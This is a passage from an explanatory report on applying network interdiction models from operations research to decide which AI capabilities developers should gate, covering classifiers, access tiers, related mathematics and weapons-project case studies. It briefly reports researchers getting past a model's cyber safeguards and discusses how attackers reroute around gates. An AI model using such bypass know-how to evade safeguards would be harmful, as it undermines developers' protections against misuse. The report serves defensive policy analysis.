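# Choosing which AI capabilities to gate with network interdiction models

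## What gating a capability means and what interdiction models do

An AI capability is something a model can do for a user, such as finding flaws in software. Gating a capability means removing it from the model or limiting who can use it. Developers gate capabilities because some people would use them to do harm, but nearly every gate also makes the model less useful to people who would not.

Network interdiction models, which come from operations research, identify which links a defender should cut in an adversary's routes to a goal when the defender can cut only a few and the adversary will then take the best remaining route. Gating seems similar because a developer can restrict only some capabilities, and an attacker who finds one way blocked will look for another. It is an open question whether the two problems are similar enough for these models to rank capabilities for gating.

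### Why a developer has to choose

Harmful and useful requests often look the same. A bank's security team looking for vulnerabilities in the bank's own software asks a model for the same things a thief would. Anthropic described this difficulty when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, saying that queries that help security professionals and biology researchers could be dangerous in other hands. The benefits of useful requests are large. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used an earlier and more restricted Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

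In *Protecting society from AI misuse*, Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) describe a Misuse–Use Tradeoff, which is unfavorable when a restriction reduces use more than misuse. They still think restricting capabilities is sometimes right, if other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and the restriction is narrow. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that safeguards can hold back beneficial uses, so heavier ones should be introduced when the risk justifies the loss.

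According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to stop some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. When it tightened the filters at the end of June, it said they would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

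### The main gates

Developers can gate a capability in the model itself or in the service around it. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, uses the same division. The earliest opportunity is before training, when a developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject from the enormous body of text that a language model learns from.

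In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further to remove a particular ability. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for dealing with released models that turn out to be dangerous, lists several ways to attempt this, including fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow set of examples) and concept erasure, which tries to remove an idea from the model's internal representations. Filtering and unlearning change the model itself, which matters for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run those, so the developer has no service in which to put a gate.

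The service runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier detects a forbidden subject, it blocks the answer or sends the request to a weaker model.

Access tiers give different users different functions. In an example from *Deployment Corrections*, a lab lets outside auditors fine-tune a model and use its full range of capabilities, while other users can do neither. Trusted access is a tier that gives vetted users capabilities the public doesn't get. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that developers give extra capabilities to cyber defenders who ask for them and can justify the need. The cruder alternative, holding back a model's general abilities, makes the model less useful to those defenders.

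All these gates act on a model or on access to one. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that they do not affect capabilities that lie in the software built around the model.

Anthropic's 2026 releases gated largely the same capability in several ways. In April the company gave Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company considered no safeguards available at the time sufficient for a wider release. On June 9 it put a model of the same class on general sale as Claude Fable 5.

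Classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is the use of one model's answers to train a rival. Flagged requests go to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions, but at launch most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker model, so the restriction affected working biologists far more than typical customers.

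The Glasswing partners got the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists while keeping the cyber safeguards on. The company can therefore gate broad capabilities separately for different groups, so choosing which ones to gate is a practical question. The arrangement has continued beyond the first release. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September Fable 5.1 was open to all while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners.

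Governments can also gate capabilities, and their restrictions can block more users than they target. On June 12, the United States applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked all users until the controls ended on June 30.

### Interdiction models in words

An interdiction model starts from a network of nodes, which are places or stages, joined by links, which the literature often calls "arcs". Each link has a number for the time or money it takes to cross, or for how much can pass through it. One player wants to get through the network using the least time or money, or to push as much as possible through it. The other wants to prevent this and has a budget, which may be money or a number of links it can cut.

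The player with the budget moves first. The opponent sees the cuts and takes the best remaining route, which is called the best response. A good set of cuts therefore leaves the opponent badly off even after rerouting, and it can differ from the set of links the opponent uses most today. Game theorists call any contest with this order of moves a Stackelberg game.

A cut can slow travel along a link without destroying it. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) describes one version of the model for road networks in which attacking a road adds a delay, and a traveller may still use that road if every other route is slower.

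The best links to cut can change completely with the size of the budget. Billingham and Martinez (2022), in *Network Interdiction*, give a six-node example in which 20 units can flow from one end to the other. With one cut, removing a link that leaves the starting node is best and reduces the flow to 5. Two cuts can reduce it to zero, but neither of the two best pairs includes the best single cut.

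Interdiction models began with the problem of bombing railways. In 1955 T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross, a retired general, wrote a secret report for the US Air Force on the rail system of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Schrijver, who got the Pentagon to declassify the report in 1999, describes it in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (2012). Harris and Ross wanted to find a way to stop the rail traffic, though mathematicians remember their work as the source of the maximum flow problem, which is to find how much a network can carry. Their network had 44 nodes and 105 links. They calculated that it could move 163,000 tons from the Soviet Union into Eastern Europe, and identified a set of links with exactly that total capacity whose loss would stop all of it.

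Some of the difficulties Harris and Ross faced still seem current. They objected to specialists' practice of treating a railway as a set of through lines, because traffic might find another route even if every one of those lines were out of action. They also had to decide what counted as a node, and chose the railways' administrative divisions because individual junctions made the map too detailed. They admitted that estimating the capacity of a single line was "largely an art", to be done by the few people with a talent for it.

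The Center for Infrastructure Defense's *What We Do* page credits Kevin Wood, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, with starting the modern study of network interdiction problems in 1993. *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (Smith and Song, 2020) describes how the field has since expanded to include chance, repeated moves and players who know different things.

The terms "attacker" and "defender" in interdiction models can be confusing. Brown and colleagues write about protecting pipelines and power grids, so their attacker is the terrorist who cuts links and their defender is whoever runs the system. They concede that "defender" is a misnomer, since this player takes no defensive action. In AI misuse, the roles are reversed. The defender is the developer or government that makes the cuts, and the attacker is the person trying to get through to a harmful goal. Letchford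 and Vorobeychik made the same reversal for computer security in *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (2013). They argue that defence is fundamentally the interdiction of attack plans, with an attacker who plans a way around the defender's measures.

### From links to capabilities

Applied to AI, a node would be a stage that an attacker has reached, and a link would be a step from one stage to the next. The link's weight would be the time, money, skill or risk of arrest that the step involves. A pathway is a sequence or network of steps that ends in harm. Access to a capable model lowers the weight of some steps and leaves others unchanged. The improvement this brings an attacker is called uplift. A gate raises the weight again.

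Landolt and colleagues use something close to this in a model of the race between people who patch a software flaw and people who exploit it. The AI model's skill determines the probability of completing each step in a given week. The estimated weekly probability of producing a working exploit is 0.14 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.26 with Mythos Preview, so the expected wait for that step falls from about seven weeks to about four. These estimates came from a language model playing a panel of five security experts, so they illustrate the idea and should not be treated as measurements.

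A gate can at most make a step as hard as it was before AI. If people could carry out the step then, they still can once it is gated, so the gate delays attackers rather than stopping them. Often it will do less than that, because other models remain available. In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then found that several less capable models, its own and other companies', could identify the same ones. For that task, the gate had been making an attacker's work little or no harder while restricting legitimate users.

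The analogy is weakest where it treats a capability as a single link. Skill at reading code may help an attacker with several steps on one pathway and with steps on quite different pathways, and it also helps the people writing patches. Gating that skill makes all those attack steps harder at once. Interdiction models can represent this. In Letchford and Vorobeychik's model, the defender picks from a list of mitigations, and a single mitigation may remove a whole set of attack actions. It may also remove something the attacker had at the outset, such as scanning software, and access to an AI model could be treated the same way. The analyst still has to work out which steps each capability helps with.

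Many steps also need things that no AI model supplies. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), the earlier version of Anderljung and colleagues' paper, points out that an attacker with an AI-designed toxin would still need the physical ingredients. A sensible list of possible cuts would therefore include measures outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. It might also include measures that don't target capabilities at all, since obtaining the means is only the first of the three stages of misuse described in GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*.

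The budget is harder to carry over to AI. An air force can measure its budget in sorties, but a developer that gates a capability mostly loses legitimate use, and a biologist's wasted afternoon and a bug that stays unpatched have no common unit. Letchford and Vorobeychik avoid a fixed budget by having the defender weigh the cost of each mitigation against the harm it prevents, but that still requires measuring both in the same unit. Their approach can also leave some attacks possible, which a developer might not want to announce. In an example from *Plan Interdiction Games* (2018), the best set of blocks leaves the attacker a route to a low-stakes target because closing every route would cost more than the attack.

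The standard interdiction model has the defender move first, and this order fits AI gating better. Developers usually set their gates before release, and attackers can then find them by sending requests. Fable 5, for example, tells users when it has rerouted a request. But the model allows each side only one move, while developers can change their gates after release. Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks of the Amazon report.

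### What researchers have published

Searches in December 2026 found no published study that applies an interdiction model to AI capabilities. Evidence on whether one would work therefore has to come from interdiction models used in other fields, records of how attackers use AI, and experiments on how much AI helps.

A few recent papers use similar models. In *PRISM* (2026), a defender decides which software tools an AI agent may use, and an attacker who sees the decision picks the entry point from which the most damage can spread. The network consists of tools, and the defender cuts it by withholding permissions. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) applies security games to AI oversight. In these games, a defender spreads limited resources over a set of targets and the attacker chooses one to hit, so the attacker does not follow a route of several steps.

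The most similar model is the game in *The Oracle's Gambit*, where an AI lab moves first and an attacker and a defender respond. The lab can release a new model to everyone at once, to defenders first, or to nobody. When Landolt and colleagues gave both sides the same model, replacing GPT-4o with Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed how well defenders fared. A head start for defenders brought the frequency back to 0.27. The best head start was 168 days, a figure that Landolt and colleagues treat as approximate. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public about two months after announcing Glasswing, but with classifiers in place, an option that the game does not include.

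The paper models a lab that releases or withholds a whole AI model, rather than choosing which abilities to withhold. It also compares how much five abilities affect whether attacks succeed. Writing and testing patches matter most, ahead of any ability on the attacker's side. If that holds in practice, gating coding skills in a way that also slowed patching could leave defenders worse off than no gate.

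## Theory: what the mathematics can and cannot rank

### Raising the cost of the cheapest route

The version of the model closest to gating is shortest-path interdiction, in which the defender tries to make even the attacker's cheapest route cost as much as possible. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction*, treat this as a problem in two levels, one inside the other:

> maximise over x in X { minimise over y in Y { Σₖ (cₖ + dₖxₖ) yₖ } }

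- k runs over the links in the network.
- cₖ is the cost of link k to the attacker if the defender leaves it alone.
- dₖ is the extra cost if the defender cuts it.
- xₖ is the defender's decision, 1 to cut link k and 0 to leave it. X contains every set of cuts that the budget allows.
- yₖ is 1 if the attacker's route uses link k and 0 if not. Y contains every route from the start to the goal.

For any set of cuts, the inner part of the formula finds the attacker's best response, which is the shortest route once the cuts have lengthened some links. The outer part picks the cuts that make that route as long as possible. If a cut destroys a link outright, dₖ is set so large that no attacker can use the link.

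In the AI case, cₖ would be the difficulty of a step for someone with a capable model, and dₖ the difficulty that a gate adds. That added difficulty cannot exceed the uplift on the step, and it is near zero if another available model does the same job. A capability that helps with several steps has a single x, so gating it makes all of those steps harder at once.

Standard optimisation software can maximise or minimise, but it cannot directly handle one inside the other. Linear-programming duality, which turns a minimisation into a maximisation with the same answer, removes the difficulty. Give every node i a number πᵢ, called its label. Set the label of the starting node to zero, and for every link k from node i to node j require that

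> πⱼ ≤ πᵢ + cₖ + dₖxₖ

Adding up these inequalities along any route shows that the goal's label cannot exceed the cost of that route. The largest label that satisfies all the inequalities is exactly the cost of the cheapest route, so the software can maximise the goal's label instead of searching for that route. Because the defender is maximising too, one calculation can choose the cuts and the labels together.

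Suppose an attacker can reach a goal through a halfway point, with 1 unit of effort for each of the two links, or go directly with 4 units. The halfway point's label can be at most 1 and the goal's at most 2, the effort required by the easier route. If the defender adds 5 units to the first link, the halfway point's label can rise to 6, but the direct link still limits the goal's label to 4. The attacker's total effort rises by only 2 units because the attacker can switch to the direct route.

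On their test problems, Israeli and Wood solved the combined problem orders of magnitude faster by breaking it up again than by solving it directly. In this type of decomposition, the software proposes some cuts, finds the best route around them, adds that route to a list, and looks for cuts that do better against the whole list. The analyst doesn't have to write out every possible route in advance, but still has to supply every link.

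The same mathematics works with chances of success instead of costs. An attacker's chance of completing a route is the product of the chances at each step, provided each step's chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *Interdicting Attack Plans with Boundedly Rational Players and Multiple Attackers* (DuBois, Peper and Albert, 2023) uses this form for computer security and calls it maximum-reliability path interdiction.

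### Limiting volume

Maximum-flow interdiction, which grew out of the railway problem, limits how much gets through a network. *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem* (Royset and Wood, 2007) gives each link k a capacity uₖ and a cost rₖ for destroying it. Setting xₖ = 1 destroys the link and reduces its capacity to zero. The opponent then sends as much as possible through the remaining links, and the interdictor tries to minimize that flow within a budget R.

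By duality, the most that can flow through a network equals the capacity of its weakest barrier, where a barrier is any set of links whose loss would separate the start from the goal. Royset and Wood prove that the interdictor can solve this problem by considering each barrier in turn, finding how much of its capacity the budget can remove, and choosing the barrier with the least capacity left. The algebra is slightly more awkward than in the shortest-path case, because applying duality directly multiplies unknowns together. Brown and colleagues describe a way to avoid this in their 2006 paper on infrastructure. They leave a destroyed link's capacity in the model but penalize the opponent prohibitively for using the link.

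The choice between the two models depends on the harm. Losses from fraud grow with the number of fraudulent messages, so a gate that stops nine tenths of them prevents most of the loss. For an attack that needs to succeed only once, the same gate may achieve nothing, because the easiest route could be in the remaining tenth. An analyst who ranks gates by how much misuse they block is using the flow model, and could reach quite different conclusions by ranking them by how much harder they make the easiest attack.

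### Any route or every task

In both models, an attacker can succeed by any complete route through the network. The branches therefore stand in an OR relation, and the defender has to deal with all the easy ones. Many harmful undertakings are more like building projects than journeys, because every task must be finished. These tasks stand in an AND relation.

In *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009) built an interdiction model for projects. Some tasks have to wait for others, and the project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path. The interdictor chooses which tasks to delay. The project's managers then reschedule to finish as early as possible, and can pay to speed up some tasks. If a milestone can be reached in more than one technical way, a decision node lets them pick one and skip the tasks belonging to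 the others. The model therefore contains both relations, because reaching such a milestone requires every task within an alternative but only one of the alternatives.

The best task to interdict can lie off the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay delays the whole project. Brown and colleagues report that military planners usually assume the best target is on that path, but a six-task example in the same paper shows an exception. Tasks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 form the critical path. Each takes four weeks, with a week's gap before the next, so the project takes 24 weeks. Interdicting any one of them adds two weeks to that task and brings the total to 26. Task 5 takes 12 weeks and runs alongside part of the chain with two weeks of slack, meaning that it could finish two weeks late without delaying the project. Interdicting Task 5 adds six weeks to it, of which the slack absorbs two,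 so the project takes 28 weeks.

The best gate depends on how much delay each gate can add and how much of that delay the rest of the project would absorb, as well as on where the attack is slow today. The common idea that a developer should find the attackers' bottleneck and gate whatever helps with it considers only the last of these. A delay of two weeks or less to Task 5, for example, would not have changed the finishing date. For the same reason, uplift on a single task can be a poor guide to uplift on the whole project. An AI model that cut Task 5 from twelve weeks to six would not change the finishing date, and neither would a gate that restored the twelve weeks.

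AND relations generally favour the defender, because making any one of the necessary tasks impossible stops the project. When any of ten routes will do, closing nine may only move the attacker to the tenth. Finding a step that all the routes share is therefore valuable, but an analyst who leaves a route out of the network can easily conclude that they all share a step when they don't.

### Why a ranked list may not exist

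A developer would like a list of capabilities in order of importance, so that it could gate the first three this year and the next two if things got worse. Such a list can be right at every length only if the best set of two gates contains the best single gate, the best set of three contains the best two, and so on, and an interdiction model does not guarantee this.

An abstract case has three capabilities, a, b and c, and five routes to the same harm. The routes cost the attacker 2 (needing a and b), 3 (needing a and c), 4 (needing only b), 5 (needing only c) and 9 (needing nothing the defender can gate). Gating a capability closes every route that needs it.

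| Gated | Costs of the routes left | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 | 2 |
| a | 4, 5, 9 | 4 |
| b | 3, 5, 9 | 3 |
| c | 2, 4, 9 | 2 |
| a and b | 5, 9 | 5 |
| a and c | 4, 9 | 4 |
| b and c | 9 | 9 |

The best single gate is a, which leaves the attacker needing 4 units of effort. The best pair is b and c, which raises that to 9. A developer that gated a first and then added the best second gate would reach only 5. Once b and c are gated, gating a as well adds nothing, because every route that needs a also needs b or c.

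Scoring each capability separately gives an even worse result. Gating c alone achieves nothing, because the cheapest route does not use it, so a list based on individual scores would put c last. Yet c belongs to the best pair, because once b is gated, gating c as well raises the attacker's cost from 3 to 9. No better method of scoring single capabilities could fix this, since the value of gating c depends on whether b is also gated.

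Operations researchers have long known about the problem. In the 2006 paper, Brown and colleagues criticise the military's use of prioritised lists of assets to defend, because the best set of size n and the best set of size n+1 "may have nothing in common". They give the example of a town choosing where to keep its bomb-disposal trucks. If the town can afford only one truck, it puts it in the centre, but if it can afford two, it puts them in two other places so that they can reach everyone sooner.

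A ranked list works if the attacker has only one route and every gate costs the same. The delays then add up, so the defender should gate the steps with the longest delays first. A single item can also stay at the top across budgets. In the nuclear case study of Brown and colleagues, one task common to all the alternatives was a weak point at every level of interdiction effort. The analyst cannot assume this and has to check it by solving the model at several budgets and comparing the answers.

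A partial ranking may also hold when the defender can spend a little on each item. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on the Security of Interdependent Systems*, study a game in which a defender divides a security budget over the parts of a system. The chance of breaking into part i falls smoothly with the amount xᵢ spent on it, as pᵢ⁰e^(−κᵢxᵢ), where pᵢ⁰ is the chance with no spending and κᵢ measures how effectively spending protects that part. They prove that above a certain budget, any part beyond the system's entry points that receives nothing will still receive nothing at every larger budget. The defender therefore has a stable list of parts to ignore, but no order for the rest. Anthropic's adjustable filters are somewhat like this kind of spending, while removing a subject from the training data is closer to an all-or-nothing cut.

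Their game also differs from ordinary interdiction in that each part has its own loss, which the defender suffers as soon as the attacker reaches that part. This matters for AI misuse because intruders can do harm, such as stealing customer records, without ever reaching their final target. Shortest-path interdiction counts harm only when the attacker reaches the goal, so a model of that type would assign no value to a gate that prevented such thefts.

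If the defender must act in stages, an analyst can at least look for the best order. The thesis *Prioritizing Interdictions on a Shortest Path Network* gives the interdictor a separate budget in each period and maximises the average length of the shortest path over all periods. In the example above, with one new gate in each of two periods, the best order is b and then c. The attacker's shortest path then has length 3 in the first period and 9 in the second, an average of 6. Starting with a gives at most 4 in the first period and 5 in the second, an average of at most 4.5. However, starting with b leaves a weaker defence in the first period. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the period lasts and how much harm could happen in it, so a developer expecting a dangerous few months might still begin with a.

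Royset and Wood drop the fixed budget and compute the whole frontier, which is the best result obtainable at each budget. They had in mind commanders who do not know how many aircraft will be available, or who want to see the trade-off between resources and effect before deciding. This would also suit a developer who cannot say in advance how much legitimate use it is willing to lose, because it gives a different set of gates for each budget. In the three-capability example, the frontier is 2 with no gates, 4 with one, and 9 with two or three.

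Replacing a fixed budget with a penalty for each gate, as Letchford and Vorobeychik do, can hide part of the frontier. Suppose each gate carries a penalty of λ for the defender, measured in the same units as the attacker's costs. Gating nothing is worth 2, gating a is worth 4 − λ, and gating b and c is worth 9 − 2λ. The pair is best if λ is below 3.5, and gating nothing is best if λ is above 3.5. No value of λ makes a the best choice, although a is the right answer for a defender limited to exactly one gate. Royset and Wood use penalties to find much of the frontier quickly and a separate search to find the points that penalties miss.

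### How hard the calculation is

Shortest-path interdiction is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Nobody knows a method that solves all cases of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Royset and Wood note that maximum-flow interdiction is also hard, even when every link takes the same amount of resources to destroy.

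Approximate answers are no easier to guarantee. Lee (2016), in *Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems*, reports an earlier proof that coming within a factor of 2 of the best possible shortest-path interdiction is NP-hard, and extends the result to any constant factor. For example, a fast method that always raised the attacker's cost to at least a hundredth of the best achievable level could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. The problem remains just as hard if the method may exceed its budget by a constant factor.

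Lee's proof assumed the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the difficulty of approximating certain puzzles. OpenAI released a proof of that conjecture in October 2026, with a certificate for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. Lee's result therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

These results concern worst-case networks. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information (2018)* describes existing exact methods as rather effective despite the problem's hardness, and Brown and colleagues solved their project model in a few minutes on a personal computer. A list of gateable capabilities would probably be short. Twenty candidates give 15,504 possible sets of five, and an ordinary computer can find the shortest route around each set. A hundred candidates and ten gates give about 17 trillion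 sets, so the analyst would need the more efficient methods.

The calculation also becomes harder if the attacker's own problem is hard. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the polynomial hierarchy (2024)* explains that interdiction problems usually remain within NP when the opponent's problem is easy, such as finding a shortest path, but may lie outside NP when the opponent's problem is NP-hard. Even evaluating a proposed set of cuts is then difficult, because it requires finding the opponent's best reply. Brown and colleagues say this may be true of project interdiction, where the opponent chooses among technologies and decides which tasks to speed up. Attack pathways that mix OR and AND relations could pose the same difficulty, though in small networks an analyst can still try the alternatives one by one.

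### Attackers who know less or choose badly

The standard model assumes that the attacker sees every cut and always finds the best way around, which few real attackers do. In the 2006 paper, Brown and colleagues call such assumptions strong but prudent. They model terrorists who cut links in infrastructure, and argue that its operators can suffer no worse than the model predicts if the terrorists turn out to be ignorant or clumsy.

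Half of this argument applies to AI gating. For any set of gates, the model gives the least effort an attacker could need. An attacker who overlooks the easiest route will need more, so the prediction is a lower bound, provided the network is accurate.

The proviso is much harder to meet when the roles are reversed. A pipeline company has good maps of its own pipelines and has to guess about the terrorists. A developer that gates capabilities has to map other people's routes to harm, including routes that nobody has tried. Assuming a clever attacker does not make up for routes missing from that map. Suppose that the example with a, b and c had one more route, which cost 4, needed none of the three capabilities and was missing from the developer's map. Gating b and c would then leave the attacker a route that cost 4, not the 9 the model predicted. Gating a alone would have had the same effect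 and left b and c open to legitimate users.

Planning for the cleverest attacker can also lead a defender to choose the wrong gates for the attackers they actually face. DuBois and colleagues show this with a small network in which thieves try to steal a server. The chance of success is 0.09 by the left path and 0.102 by the right, and the defender can install only one of three security controls. An opportunist who ignores defences takes the right path, so the best control against opportunists is the one that protects that path most. A slightly more strategic thief expects the defender to protect the right path and goes left, which calls for a different control. If three quarters of the thieves are opportunists and a quarter are strategic, the third control is best. The network is the same in all three cases, so the best control depends entirely on what the defender believes about the thieves.

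DuBois and colleagues' full model starts with attackers who ignore the defender, then adds attackers who anticipate the defender, and so on through higher levels of sophistication. They cite evidence that most people do not get beyond the second or third level.

Ranked lists can still work fairly well in this model if the defender has a fixed belief about which paths attackers will take. Controls then have diminishing returns, meaning that a control never helps more when others are already in place. DuBois and colleagues prove that simple methods can then achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. If all controls cost the same, one such method is to keep adding whichever control helps most, which amounts to working down a list. The example with a, b and c doesn't meet this condition, because the attacker reroutes in response to each gate, so c is worth nothing alone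 and 6 after b. How much a developer loses by using a ranked list therefore depends largely on how readily attackers switch paths, which is an empirical question.

Attackers may also choose well most of the time but not always. Mai, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, model this with quantal response, a rule under which the probability of taking a route is proportional to exp(U/μ). U is the route's total value to the attacker, and μ measures how erratic the attacker is. As μ approaches zero, the attacker becomes perfectly rational. If a route's value is minus its cost and μ is 1, then with no gates about 64% of attackers in the three-capability example take the route that costs 2, 24% the one that costs 3, and 9% the one that costs 4. Under this rule, gates on higher-cost routes have some value even while the lowest-cost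 route remains open, so c would no longer score zero.

Modeling an erratic attacker makes the defender's calculation harder. The problem is NP-hard even with a rational attacker, and an erratic one adds many local peaks, where a search can stop even though a better answer exists elsewhere. Mai and colleagues give a fast method for finding a local peak and identify conditions under which solving a simpler problem gives an answer close to the best. The analyst must also estimate μ, which requires data on how attackers choose.

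Defenders can benefit from choosing cuts at random if the attacker can't see which links are cut. Suppose two routes are equally good and the defender can close only one. An attacker who sees the cut will take the other route, but if the defender chooses by a hidden coin toss, the attacker is stopped half the time. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction (2013)* analyses defences in which the defender chooses probabilities instead of a fixed set of links. The best probabilities are easy to compute for a single cut, but with two or more cuts the problem is NP-hard in the version where the attacker plans whole paths.

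Randomisation works only if attackers must commit to a route before they learn which one is blocked. It would do little for a gate on a public AI service, where someone can send a request, see it refused and then try another approach. It is better suited to checks that users do not see, such as a manual review of a sample of accounts, than to refusals.

Both sides can learn when the game is repeated. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* studies an interdictor who starts with incomplete information and repeatedly faces the same evader, who may be greedy or strategic. An evader who always takes the easiest route reveals it to the interdictor, and might do better in the long run by sometimes taking a harder one. For AI developers, this means that logs of past misuse show the routes attackers chose under the gates in place at the time,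 which may not include the routes they would switch to if those were blocked.

Developers can change their gates after release as well. Brown and colleagues considered repeated moves in their project model but limited each side to one, partly because a longer game might be impossible to solve. They argue that the shorter game still gives a safe estimate, because an interdictor who holds some effort back can run the model again after seeing the response and will do no worse than under the original plan. The argument covers projects, where the only aim is delay and the interdictor can always go back to that plan. It holds less well for gates on an AI model whose parameters are already public, because the developer has no later move.

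## Case studies: interdiction models of weapons projects, smuggling and computer networks

An interdiction model finds the best cuts in a network that the analyst has already described. Whether those cuts would hinder a real adversary depends on the description, and researchers have built such descriptions for weapons projects, smuggling routes and computer networks. The studies closest to AI gating make many recommendations but have no evidence of how real adversaries responded when someone followed them. Their data range from real software flaws and records of break-ins to random numbers.

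### Delaying a weapons project

Brown and colleagues' unusually detailed model of a secret nuclear-weapons project concerns an imaginary developing country that has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and wants a first small batch of weapons as soon as possible. The project has about 200 tasks, 600 links recording which tasks must wait for which others, and a choice among three technologies. The state has limited energy, materials and labour. The interdictor uses only mild, non-military measures, because Brown and colleagues assume it wants to avoid giving cause for war. Each measure adds a fixed delay to one task, and all take effect before the project begins.

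Without interdiction, the state finishes its weapons project in 260 weeks. Brown and colleagues then let the interdictor make two cuts. If the state neither expects nor notices the cuts, it keeps to its original plan and takes 356 weeks. If it sees them, it can change technology and reallocate its money freely, but it still takes 348 weeks. The state therefore recovers only 8 of the 96 weeks of delay by knowing about the cuts. This is encouraging for AI gating, since users can easily find most gates.

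The gain is small because all three technologies share the weak point mentioned earlier, a type of task that appears in every interdiction plan the algorithm settled on. A state that switched technologies would face the same obstacle again. Without it, the state could apparently switch and lose hardly any time, since the three technologies take 192, 192 and 196 weeks at full speed, although their costs range from $108 million to $318 million.

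The paper also reports how long the project takes with different numbers of cuts and two budgets for the state. The search sometimes stopped before proving that its plan was the best, so the table includes the longest delay a better plan could achieve.

| Cuts | Weeks if the state has $380 million | Weeks if the state has $480 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 260 |
| 1 | 316 | 312 (at most 316) |
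| 2 | 350 | 340 |
| 3 | 352 (at most 374) | 352 (at most 364) |
| 4 | 368 (at most 387) | 368 (at most 377) |

Most of the delay comes from the first two cuts. After two cuts, an extra $100 million saves the state about ten weeks, slightly more than the eight weeks it saved by knowing about the cuts. The state's budget is a guess, so the exact eight-week figure deserves little weight, though the broader finding that adaptation helps the state only a little may well hold.

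Brown and colleagues also found cases in which several plans delayed the project equally, and they suggest that policymakers choose among these on other grounds. A developer could likewise break ties between sets of gates by picking the one that burdens legitimate users least.

The model's inputs are much weaker than its structure. Brown and colleagues label the costs as fictitious. Every task has one of twelve assumed delays, from 4 to 60 months, and one of four assumed prices, from $0.2 million to $1.7 million. The longest delay is as long as the whole undisturbed project. The paper's runs vary the number of cuts and the state's resources, but they do not show whether the same type of task would still rank first under different delays. There is dispute over whether experts can supply such numbers for an intelligent adversary, notably in assessments of bioterrorism risk.

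The way the model counts cuts is a less obvious weakness. The recurring task comes in three versions, one for each technology, and an interdictor with a budget of one cut can delay all three because the model applies the budget separately to each technology. Each budget covers the tasks that every project needs and those specific to that technology. Brown and colleagues justify this by assuming that the interdictor will learn which technology the state chose before it has to act, and will then cut only the relevant version. Without that intelligence, an interdictor with one cut would delay one version and leave the state two others that are almost as fast. The robust result therefore requires an obstacle that recurs on every route, and an interdictor that either learns the adversary's choice in time or has enough resources to block every version.

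For AI, this assumption is harmless where one capability helps with every version of a step, because a single gate covers them all. It would be much too optimistic for steps that belong to only one route, because a developer rarely knows which route a user is following and so has to gate those steps in advance on every route or leave some ungated.

Brown and colleagues tried one case outside the three technologies, in which the state buys a key input instead of producing it. The project then takes 208 weeks, or 244 after two cuts. Buying the input skips a very long stage but saves only 52 weeks, because other necessary work was going on alongside that stage. The two cuts add only 36 weeks, compared with 88 before. A route that the analyst overlooked could therefore more than halve the value of interdiction, even in a model as thorough as this one.

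The paper does not compare its predictions with the history of any weapons programme. A convincing comparison would be hard to make, because there have been few such programmes and governments keep secret both their timetables and the efforts to delay them.

### Smugglers who could start anywhere

The weapons project has a single starting point, but someone who wants to stop nuclear smuggling doesn't know where the smuggler will set out from. In *Models for Nuclear Smuggling Interdiction*, Morton, Pan and Saeger (2007) model where to place radiation sensors on a transport network when the defender knows only the probability of each combination of origin and destination. The smuggler then takes the route from his origin with the best chance of evading detection, and the defender places the sensors to minimize the average of those chances. In a second version, the smuggler knows about only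 some of the sensors.

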